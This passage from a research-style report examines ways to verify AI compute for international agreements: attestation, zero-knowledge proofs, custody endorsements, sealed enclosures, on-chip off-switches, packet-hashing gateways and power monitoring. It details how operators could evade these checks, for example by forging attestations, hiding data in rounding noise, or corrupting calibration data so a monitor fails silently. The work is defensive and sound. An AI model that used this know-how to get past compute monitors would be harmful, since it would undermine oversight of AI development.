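The multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number, so the result stays at a fixed length. Numbers can be multiplied in any order, so every shuffle of the same dataset gives the same *M*, but altering or substituting a record changes it. Including each record's position reveals an operator that supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 12.

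Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the task, so it mattered most for quick tasks:

| Task | Without measurements | With measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Training GPT-2, a small model | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Preparing a sample of text | 236 seconds | 379 seconds |
| Answering one question with Llama-3.1-8B | 15 seconds | 43 seconds |
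| Answering 50 questions in one session | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

The single question took so long because the system had to hash the whole model first. Producing the signed reports added only about a second. Both columns include the slowdown from the TEE.

GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and the largest models have many thousands of times more. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, although an agreement would most need to check that kind of training. The reports also cover only the training that the developer chooses to run inside the system, so they could prove that the developer trained model B as declared, but not that it trained nothing else.

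### Proofs that need no trusted chip

All these designs depend on the chip's manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that dependence. The provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds, without learning the weights.

Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. The prover also has to use a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

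The time needed to generate a proof has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Another, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 0.4 seconds per token. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model that are 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM's, though on a faster GPU and without hiding the weights. Xia and colleagues also list a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100.

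Proofs still take far more computing time than confidential mode. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) reports knowing of no full-proof system more efficient than FlashProve, whose proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt. The overhead is even greater for training. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving an eight-week training run would occupy the same chips for about 150 years.

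Proving something about the finished model takes less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a committed model meets its training objective on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input, the parts of the calculation that the system covers took 131 seconds to prove, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. Like an attestable audit, this ties a test result to a particular model, but it needs no TEE.

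Song also points out that full proofs usually cover a whole-number approximation of the model. The version that serves users rounds differently, so an honest provider may be unable to prove some of its real answers. Song's alternative checks random samples of the calculations that the served model performed. One proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the default settings tolerate errors in just under half of the computation.

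The more basic limit for monitoring a building is that these proofs cover a calculation, not the machine that ran it. Song's proof shows that the provider holds a valid calculation for an answer, but not which chips performed it or what else they did that day.

### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies the software a machine is running, but even approved software may be flawed or malicious. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a TEE will faithfully run whatever code it receives. If the approved monitor has a bug that makes it skip every job longer than a day, its attestation reports will still be valid, but its log will omit the longest training runs. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. Publishing the software in a permanent log makes a malicious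 version harder to hide, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will inspect it.

Even if the right software loads, an intruder who later exploits a flaw in the monitor may change what it does without changing the hash that the hardware took at the start. Imamura describes a Linux feature that also hashes files as the machine uses them, and PS-UIE records programs as they run. These measures can reveal a new program, but may miss an approved one that malicious data has caused to misbehave.

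The report also cannot cover work that never runs on the attested machine. The verifier sends random numbers only to declared machines, so those can pass every check while undeclared machines train a forbidden model.

The operator can also turn the machine off. Schnabl et al. and Chantasantitam et al. both exclude denial of service from the attacks their systems address. A missing or failed report therefore needs consequences, just as a missing heartbeat does. The Trusted Computing Group notes that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only stores the results where nobody looks. But strict enforcement requires very reliable equipment, because one false failure could disqualify hardware worth millions.

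A standard report also doesn't establish where the machine is or who has it. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the chip is genuine, but a genuine chip produces equally valid signatures in a declared building and in a secret one. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it. A verifier may therefore decide to trust only devices in a secure place, such as its own premises, but the AI monitor is on the operator's premises.

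## What is attestation worth when the operator can open the machine?

A data centre's operator employs its technicians, holds the keys to the server room and can take a machine apart overnight. In late 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge attestations on current server hardware, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) recount in *Proof of Cloud*. An operator that can forge an attestation can run an altered monitor while appearing to run the approved one. The verifier would then accept the altered monitor's signing key and trust every record signed with it.

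### What the manufacturers promise

Neither Intel nor AMD considers this a fault it must fix. Intel (2025) excludes such attacks from the protection it offers, and advises anyone who relies on a machine's attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. A day later, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that new research on its current server processors had not changed this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also puts physical attacks out of scope and rules out countermeasures. A software update could not help, because the weakness is in the processor's hardware. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

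The exclusion makes sense for the customers Intel and AMD had in mind. A company that rents machines from a cloud provider worries that the provider's software, or an intruder who has taken it over, might read its data. It relies on the provider's guards to keep people with tools away from the machines. In the building with 10,000 AI chips, the adversary is the operator, who employs the guards, and Intel and AMD did not design this hardware to resist an adversary with physical access.

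Attestation still works against anyone who can reach the machine only through its software, such as a remote intruder, an AI agent or a deployer that rents the chips. In *Part II*, the technical volume of a report on hardware for AI agreements, Petrie and Aarne (2025) judge that attestation may be enough for regulation within one country, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat it. They doubt it would stop a sophisticated party with unrestricted physical access, and note that NVIDIA did not claim such protection for its GPUs.

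### Signed statements of custody

One response leaves the hardware as it is and adds a custody endorsement, a signed statement of who physically controls the machine. An ordinary attestation report doesn't contain this information. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines. Anyone with a suitable Intel server could run that firmware in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre. At the time of the post, Amazon and Microsoft signed their customers' attestations in a way that identified the company, but Google did not do so for ordinary protected virtual machines, nor did smaller hosts such as OVH.

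Rezabek and colleagues call their solution Data Center Execution Assurance. It relies on a second security chip in the server, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores hashes of the software the machine loads at startup.

1. The cloud company signs a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers.
2. The protected virtual machine produces its usual report, which also vouches for the TPM's signing key.
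3. The TPM signs its own hashes of the startup software.
4. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the two sets of hashes match.

Without the last step, a deployer could combine a report from a machine in its own office with a TPM signature from a machine it rents at Google. The researchers prove in a formal model that their scheme prevents this, even if the host's software is malicious. They built it on Google's servers with Intel TDX. According to Sakurai, the TPM's signature takes about 0.3 to 0.55 seconds.

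Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement does not need a TPM. Each report from one of Intel's protected machines includes an identifier for the machine. The owner, or a company acting for it, signs a statement that this identifier belongs to the owner. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the report.

Intel has released the tools for this. The first version of its generator could only extract the identifiers, according to Benny_Intel's post on the company's forum, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. By July 2026, Intel's open-source programs could also issue and check endorsements, according to *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). The format is still a draft, and an endorsement exists only if the machine's owner decides to issue one.

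An endorsement of this kind identifies a machine's owner but not its location, so an operator could move the machine from the declared building to a secret one and the endorsement would stay valid. Endorsements from Intel's generator last five years by default, and the draft provides no direct way to revoke an individual endorsement. If the owner sells the machine before its endorsement expires, Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless.

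Sakurai's TEE Anchor, from September 2026, applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Any organisation can sign certificates for the identifiers of its own chips and publish a list of those it has withdrawn. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines.

In these three schemes, the company that holds the machine can vouch for itself. An alliance that is also called Proof of Cloud sends people to check in person. Its members keep a shared register of where each chip is, and a majority must approve each addition. The Ritual engineer's post describes three planned levels, but only the lowest, human witnesses, was running. The higher levels would add the TPM method and continuous monitoring.

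| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company | The machine is one of that company's servers |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or a company acting for it | The machine belongs to the named owner |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | The organisation says it manages the machine |
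| Proof of Cloud alliance | Witnesses from other organisations | The machine was in a certain place when they visited |

Inspection by witnesses is slow. If the building's 10,000 chips sit in 1,250 machines and each machine takes ten minutes to check, one witness would need more than five working weeks. The operator could also start moving machines as soon as the witness left.

### Trusting whoever runs the building

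Suppose a deployer tells a regulator that it runs an approved AI model and a monitor on machines rented from a large cloud company. Without a custody endorsement, the deployer could run a different model on a machine in its own office, open that machine and forge the reports. If the regulator accepts only machines that the cloud company has endorsed, the deployer would have to get past the cloud company's guards to open one.

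The same endorsement gives very little protection against the cloud company. In the example building, the operator would sign a true statement that the machines belong to it, and it could still open them. Bronk and colleagues write that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the endorsing organisation's machines.

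Rezabek and colleagues defend this trust on economic grounds. They treat the data centre as a disinterested third party because a provider that tampered with its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The Ritual engineer's post quotes a similar argument from Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's attestation before moving to Apple. Glaze argues that no sensible cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy its business.

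This argument is convincing for a cloud company with thousands of customers who could leave. An AI developer that runs its own data centre has no such customers, and may value a forbidden model more than its reputation as a host. A government that runs a data centre has even less to fear from lost business. Governments can also pressure private hosts. The Ritual engineer's post warns that a cloud company might have to give a government access without telling the customer, and reports that in 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which are secret demands for records.

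Endorsements give the verifier a list of chips to inspect. They also limit what an operator can do with a stolen attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one chip's identifier. If the verifier accepts only listed identifiers, an operator that steals one key can impersonate that chip but can't use the key to fake additional chips.

Another option is to put the monitor's machines in a building that belongs to neither side. Moving 10,000 AI chips there may be impractical, but a ledger such as CORDE's runs on a handful of machines. If three independent hosts each keep a copy, the operator can't alter a record undetected unless all three cooperate, since one honest copy would reveal the change. According to the Ritual engineer's post, adding hosts makes secrecy harder, because each one is another place where the data could leak. Storing only hashes on the hosts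 avoids much of this risk.

Like the witnesses that countersign a log, a neutral host can't tell whether the records it receives are true. For agreements between rival states, it would also be extremely difficult to find or create a third party that all major powers would trust, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

### A sealed box with its own processor

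Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that would do the work of that third party inside the operator's building. They call it flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their report.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small extra processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip would pass through this processor, which could check claims about the work and sign the results. To limit the computing that goes into a model, for example, each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to the chip's intermediate results, recording how many calculations went into them. Other guarantee processors would add up the receipts. The verifier might then receive a single signed statement that training used less computing than the agreed amount, without learning the exact figure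 or anything about the model.

The design would be public so that both sides of an agreement could look for hidden weaknesses. They could also take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the published design.

Sensors in the enclosure would monitor it for tampering. One option is a fine wire mesh in the walls whose electrical properties change when someone damages it. A battery would keep the sensors working if the operator cut the power. If the sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. It could also permanently disable the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely.

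Whether tampering must permanently disable a device depends on whether the adversary wants to cheat in secret or is willing to cheat openly, a distinction drawn by Petrie and Aarne. Tamper evidence is enough to deter secret cheating, as long as nobody can open many devices unnoticed. Tamper evidence would not have stopped Iran, which openly had the IAEA's cameras removed. A country that has decided to leave an agreement doesn't mind broken seals, but it can't take its computing power with it if opening the enclosures destroys the chips.

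However, a faulty sensor can destroy a working chip. If one enclosure in a thousand misfired each year, the building would lose ten chips a year. A false alarm would cost less if it erased only the keys, because the operator could return the device to be checked and given new keys.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to build all this into the leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding enclosures and processors to existing chips would be faster. The earliest systems might have little more than locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras, with a mechanism that erases the machine's startup code if someone gets in.

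### Heat, cables and repairs

Banks already keep their cryptographic keys in sealed modules, but those modules are small and produce little heat. An NVIDIA B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and a sealed enclosure would have to let that heat out.

Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the enclosure wall. If it runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it surrounds both the chip and the plate, air or liquid has to cross it. Air needs openings, which designers might fill with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside. Sensors could check the foam's shape by radio. In a liquid-cooled machine, a closed loop could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall.

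Cables have to cross the wall too, and the operator could read or change the data on them, so the device would have to encrypt whatever it sends. For an NVIDIA H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between chips would take the equivalent of about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its slower connection to the wider network about 0.5 per cent. If the chip's memory were outside the wall, encrypting that traffic would take about 11 per cent, which is a strong reason to keep the memory inside. Operators also pack chips closely because longer cables cost more and add delay, and bulky enclosures would push the chips further apart.

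A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, avoids many of these problems because fewer cables cross the wall and the designers don't have to fit it tightly around each type of chip. But it makes repairs harder. If each chip has a 5 per cent chance of failing within a year, a rack of 72 chips has a 97 per cent chance of at least one failure in that time, and a technician can't replace the broken chip without opening the enclosure.

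The operator could install spare chips and leave the broken ones inside. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is easier when chips communicate through central switches than when each chip passes data to its neighbours in a grid, as in Google's systems. A rack-sized enclosure also gives the operator a larger surface to attack and more to gain from breaking in.

As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne think AI developers might accept 1 to 2 per cent in extra costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if a regulation required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support.

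### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

An operator that gets through an enclosure undetected can reach everything inside it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip that would have thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered among its ordinary ones, so that there is no single barrier to defeat. Each block would perform a simple task the chip can't work without, such as directing data left or right, and would stop if it ran out of authorisation.

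1. When the chip starts, each block has an allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to whoever authorises its use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and at zero the block stops working.

To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks separately, without damaging the working circuits beside them. Stealing a key from the chip would not help, because the blocks need only the authoriser's public key, which is part of their wiring and cannot be used to sign licences.

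Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of it. Every block needs its own licence, so the building would need 100 million licences for each renewal. With daily renewals, the authoriser would have to produce about 1,160 signatures a second, which an ordinary server can do.

This design would also affect chips that the monitor can't see. A verifier can't learn about 400 undeclared chips from attestation or enclosures, but if those chips had security blocks, they would stop working unless someone licensed them. An off-switch can't show what a licensed chip is doing, but the authoriser could require recent evidence from a monitor before renewing each licence. An operator that disabled the monitor would then lose the use of its chips within days. This would give whoever signs the licences a great deal of power over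 the building.

Designers can't add the blocks to existing chips. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion and no state backing, which could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a more ambitious case, partly because the state may have helped design or manufacture them.

### Seals and inspections

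For chips already in use, Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear inspection. They mention Cold War seals that can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data centre's chips undetected. Cameras help only if the recordings survive, and some recordings at both Xi'an and Karaj did not survive.

Inspectors can't examine the seals on 10,000 enclosures at every visit. Suppose the operator has opened 100 of them and the inspectors check 300 at random. Each opened enclosure has a 97 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the operator has opened only one, the inspectors have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and they would have to check 9,500 enclosures to raise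 that to 95 per cent.

These figures apply only if an inspector always recognises an opened enclosure. The table shows what happens if a skilled operator can sometimes hide the traces.

| Enclosures opened | Inspector recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

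If inspectors detect tampering with a seal only one time in ten, inspecting 300 enclosures is about as useful as inspecting 30 with perfect seals. Repeated visits help if the traces of tampering last. With perfect seals and a new random sample of 300 every month, the chance of finding a single opened enclosure rises to 31 per cent over a year.

The harm from opening a single enclosure depends on what is inside. If each device has its own key and covers one chip, the operator gains control of one ten-thousandth of the building's computing power. A secret training run would take thousands of chips, and inspectors would almost certainly notice that many opened enclosures. But if all the devices share a key, opening one is enough to forge records for the whole building, and a 3 per cent chance of detection is close to useless. The same applies if one machine keeps the log for all the others,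 so inspectors should check that machine on every visit.

The operator could also open an enclosure, report it as broken and throw it away. Inspectors therefore need to count the failed devices and examine them too. If the operator can't produce one, the inspectors should treat it as opened.

### Can an enclosure withstand a state's laboratory?

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, although early versions may have to compromise on security. But Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. They count four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under NIST's standard for such modules. Nobody has publicly broken them, but their makers reveal little about how they work, and intelligence agencies don't disclose successful attacks.

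Hardware security specialists have been more cautious. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2024 workshop that brought them together with machine-learning and policy researchers. It lists protection against physical attack by well-resourced parties, possibly including states, among the problems that still need research.

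The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an enclosure can be useful even if a state can open it. Its usefulness depends largely on the cost of opening each additional enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne find difficult to estimate. If every enclosure costs $100,000 to defeat, opening all 10,000 costs $1 billion. If a laboratory can learn the method on a few samples and then open the rest for $1,000 each, the total is about $10 million, which any state that wants a forbidden model could afford.

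A state that wants to cheat secretly also has to hide the evidence of tampering on almost every enclosure it opens. Suppose its laboratory can restore 99 out of 100 enclosures so well that no inspector could tell they had been opened. If the state opened all 10,000, 100 would still show visible traces, and a random check of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This is the best argument for enclosures that are good but not perfect. It doesn't apply to a state that cheats openly, because only permanently disabling the chips can stop that. Such a state can also practise on as many chips as it is willing to destroy.

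Better hardware may eventually make signing keys harder to extract. The Ritual engineer's post describes research on chips that derive the key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. One such research programme is due to take four years, and a complete processor built on these principles has not yet reached the feasibility study stage.

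Early versions of flexHEG will probably also need occasional physical inspections, and the inspectors will need a register of every device's owner and location. David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, originally wanted devices so secure that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. He, Petrie and their colleagues now think it implausible that anyone could justifiably trust a device that much before it has seen wide use.

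## Can the monitor work from outside the machines it watches?

Attestation, sealed enclosures and off-switches all depend on hardware that the operator keeps and may learn to open. A verifier can also monitor the AI chips from outside, by watching the data that moves through their network cables and the electricity they draw through their power cables.

### Why not rely on the chip?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of evidence that rival states could use to check each other's large-scale AI work. One layer is built into the AI chips and includes the secure startup and protected memory that attestation relies on. Two layers use separate devices. Network taps read data passing between machines, and sensors measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services.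 Any layer, if fully implemented, should be able to expose a large violation by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

The chip gives the most detailed view because it has direct access to the code and data it runs. But the verifier then depends on the same chip to do the work and to report on it. Chip companies have commercial reasons to put speed first, since fixing a security feature can delay the whole product. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A flaw in the hardware itself usually stays for the chip's lifetime, and replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

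A separate monitor can be simple and slow, come from suppliers the verifier trusts, and be added to chips already in use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, favours outside measurement for similar reasons. It says that when the adversary is a state, attestations from inside that state's own data centre are unlikely to be enough by themselves. Outside measurements are coarser but in some ways harder to manipulate. Their coarseness is also useful, because a power meter reveals few trade secrets.

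Monitoring from outside is less precise because a chip's activity has to be inferred, so it suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Accurate results might take one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Tapping every link between chips would mean redesigning some of the fastest and most proprietary parts of the machine.

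The layers that rely on people need no new technology. They also protect the monitoring devices, because defeating a monitor requires staff who might disclose it, and many people work on large AI models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. This protection weakens as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

### A gateway on every cable

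The most detailed design for a network tap is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues would place on every link between a data centre and the outside world. When an AI model answers a customer's question, the answer leaves the data centre as a series of packets, each with contents and a header that holds addresses and other technical details.

1. The gateway overwrites header fields that could hold any value, because an operator might use them to carry a hidden message. It fills them with zeros or random numbers.
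2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message either.
3. A processor computes one hash for each group of packets.
4. The answer goes to the customer, and the hash goes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The operator keeps the original data.

The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic, so it hashes readable data. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted data and the operator stores the keys.

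Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed under deliberately wasteful assumptions, such as sending every token in its own packet with 200 bytes of overhead. A site with 100,000 chips would need to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The building with 10,000 chips would need a tenth as much storage.

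### Two sides, no shared processor

The operator has reason to fear that the gateway will leak its customers' data, and the verifier has reason to fear that the operator will tamper with the hashes. Rival states have found it very hard to agree that any complex chip is safe. The design therefore puts each processor under the control of only one side and lets the other side monitor what it sends.

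Passive optical splitters let a monitor work from outside the machines it watches. A splitter divides the light in one fibre between two others, so both carry the same signal. It has no software, and either side can inspect it. Isolators, which let light through in only one direction, stop whoever receives the copy from interfering with the original.

The verifier relies on the processor that computes the hashes. The operator receives a copy of everything that processor sends and compares it with hashes calculated from its own data. If the processor added a customer's name, the operator would see a mismatch. The hashes then pass through a device that the operator controls, which resends them at regular intervals so that their timing can't carry a message to the verifier. Another splitter returns this device's output to the verifier's processor, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

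Whoever chose the random numbers in the packet headers could also use them as a code, so both sides help choose them. Each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them digit by digit, writing 1 where the binary digits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator picked 0110 and the verifier picked 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can control the result, and it is random as long as one of them chose at random. The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so each knows which number should appear in the next header.

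The operator also needs protection from a verifier that tries to guess the data behind a hash. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover an ordinary phrase of up to about six tokens within a month. Hashing a hundred packets together removes the danger. Much larger groups would make checking laborious, because the operator would have to produce everything in a group for the verifier to check one hash.

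### Challenging the record

The verifier makes a challenge by picking a stored hash. The operator looks up the questions and answers in the group of packets that hash covers and sends them to a secure facility, which rebuilds the packets and hashes them again. A match proves that the operator has handed over the same data that left the building. The facility must then run the declared AI model on the same questions to see whether it gives the same answers, and decide whether the work was allowed. Cankaya and colleagues leave both tasks to other research.

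As with job records, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96 per cent chance of finding misreporting of 0.1 per cent. Packet hashes have an advantage over job records, though, because each covers about the same small amount of data, so a large transfer has to appear in many of them.

On the same wasteful assumptions, the building with 10,000 chips would send out about 350 terabytes a day. A forbidden one-terabyte model sent out in a single day would make up 0.29 per cent of that traffic, and 1,000 challenges would have about a 94 per cent chance of hitting part of it. Spreading the transfer over a hundred days would not help the operator if the verifier made 1,000 challenges every day, because the hundredfold increase in challenges would offset the hundredfold drop in the model's share of the traffic.

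A hit is useful only if the facility can tell that the declared model did not produce the data. This is the weakest point of the scheme, because rerunning a model does not always give the same answer. Chips round numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the result slightly. A check that tolerates these differences also leaves room for hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that room at about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips at full load, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Smuggling the same model out of the example building would take about 46 days. Exactly reproducible answers would close the gap, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that produces them, reportedly with little loss of speed.

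The scheme also assumes that someone physically watches the site. One unmonitored cable, a radio transmitter or a disk in a technician's bag would bypass the gateway. Even a perfect gateway doesn't stop a forbidden training run, though it makes the resulting model hard to get out. That is a serious obstacle for an operator that wants to sell the model, but less so for one that can use it on site and send out only a short result, such as a design or a decision.

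The gateway's speed is still untested in hardware. A simulation in ordinary software handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. Other groups have built packet-cleaning devices that work at that speed, so closing the gap looks feasible with further engineering.

### Reading a chip's electric current

To detect forbidden work while it is still inside the building, a verifier needs a different measurement. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes an experiment in which a coil clamped around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip measured the current about 200,000 times a second. The experiment produced 23.4 hours of recordings.

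In this arrangement, the operator declares everything the chip will do, which here meant reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Software learned the patterns of electrical current during this declared work and flagged anything different. It needed no examples of forbidden work, so the verifier did not have to anticipate every way of disguising it.

On the test day, the chip ran 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, hidden among declared answers. The monitor detected all of them. The median delay was 3.0 seconds for the 141 episodes that set off a new alarm. The other 47 began while an alarm was already on.

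It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, at a moment when the chip was idle. It raised none while the chip was answering users, but that took up less than half an hour of the test. With so little data, the monitor could still average as many as six false alarms an hour over a longer test. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day across the example building, far more than inspectors could investigate.

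The chip also ran a small model, with 168 million parameters, and worked alone, whereas the largest training runs use thousands of chips. The operator could not touch the sensor, did not adapt its methods to the detector, and had only one model to declare. A company that rents chips to hundreds of customers would have to declare and record every kind of work those customers do.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip was running undeclared work. When the chip ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. Nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate, and an alarm here would deserve the same treatment.

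### Loud and silent failure

The monitor can be no more reliable than its recordings of declared work, which come from a chip whose workload the operator controls. The software learns what declared work looks like from some of these recordings. A separate set is used to choose the threshold, which is how unusual the current must be before the monitor flags it. In the experiment, the threshold was set so that 95 per cent of this second set would pass.

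A loud failure raises alarms during permitted work, so the verifier knows something is wrong. When recordings of idle time were missing from both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which made it useless but also made the failure obvious.

A monitor that fails silently misses forbidden work and raises no alarm during permitted work. In one test, idle time was missing from the recordings the software learned from but present in those used to set the alarm threshold. The software therefore rated idle time as very unusual. Because the threshold had to let most idle time through, it was set so high that forbidden training passed too. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes, but its record for the day looked better than that of the working monitor, which had raised one false alarm. An honest clerical mistake could cause this failure.

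Deliberately corrupting the recordings that set the threshold has the same effect. Once training made up about 5 per cent of those recordings, the monitor no longer detected the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It also raised fewer alarms on declared work. Its heartbeats would still have arrived on time, and its log would have been complete and correctly signed.

The verifier therefore has to witness the recordings and make sure no training takes place during them. It should also spread them over several days, because in a smaller test, a monitor that had learned from one short session flagged 29 per cent of the declared answers recorded on other days.

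### What a test signal reveals

A verifier can check for silent failure by running a workload the monitor should flag. In the experiment, the test was a period of ordinary, undisguised training. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the monitor with the missing idle recordings flagged 0.17 per cent, so a single test would have revealed the failure.

The same test would have missed the deliberate corruption. At the level of contamination that hid the disguised run completely, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of ordinary training. Ordinary training differs so much from declared work that it exceeds even a raised threshold, while the disguised run was similar enough to declared work to stay below it.

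A successful test therefore shows that the monitor can detect work at least as unusual as the test signal. To find out whether the monitor would detect a cheater's work, the verifier needs test signals that resemble declared work as closely as the cheater's would, and it can only estimate how closely that is. It should also repeat the tests after every recalibration, since changing the threshold can make the monitor miss signals it previously detected.

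### One meter for a whole building

Clamping a coil around every chip would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) investigates whether a single meter on a building's power supply could detect a large training run.

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then draw less power while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Answering users produces no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The frequency of the training cycle drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. The researchers therefore use the Viterbi algorithm, which looks for the most plausible path of a slowly changing frequency through the noise and also helps to find faint signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data.

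In simulations with a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. It raised false alarms in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods without a large run. A day has 288 such periods, so a building with no large runs would trigger about three false alarms a day.

To reduce them, the researchers combine the evidence from many periods. For each one they calculate *p*, the chance that declared work would look at least as much like training as the data does. They convert it into a score,

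*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

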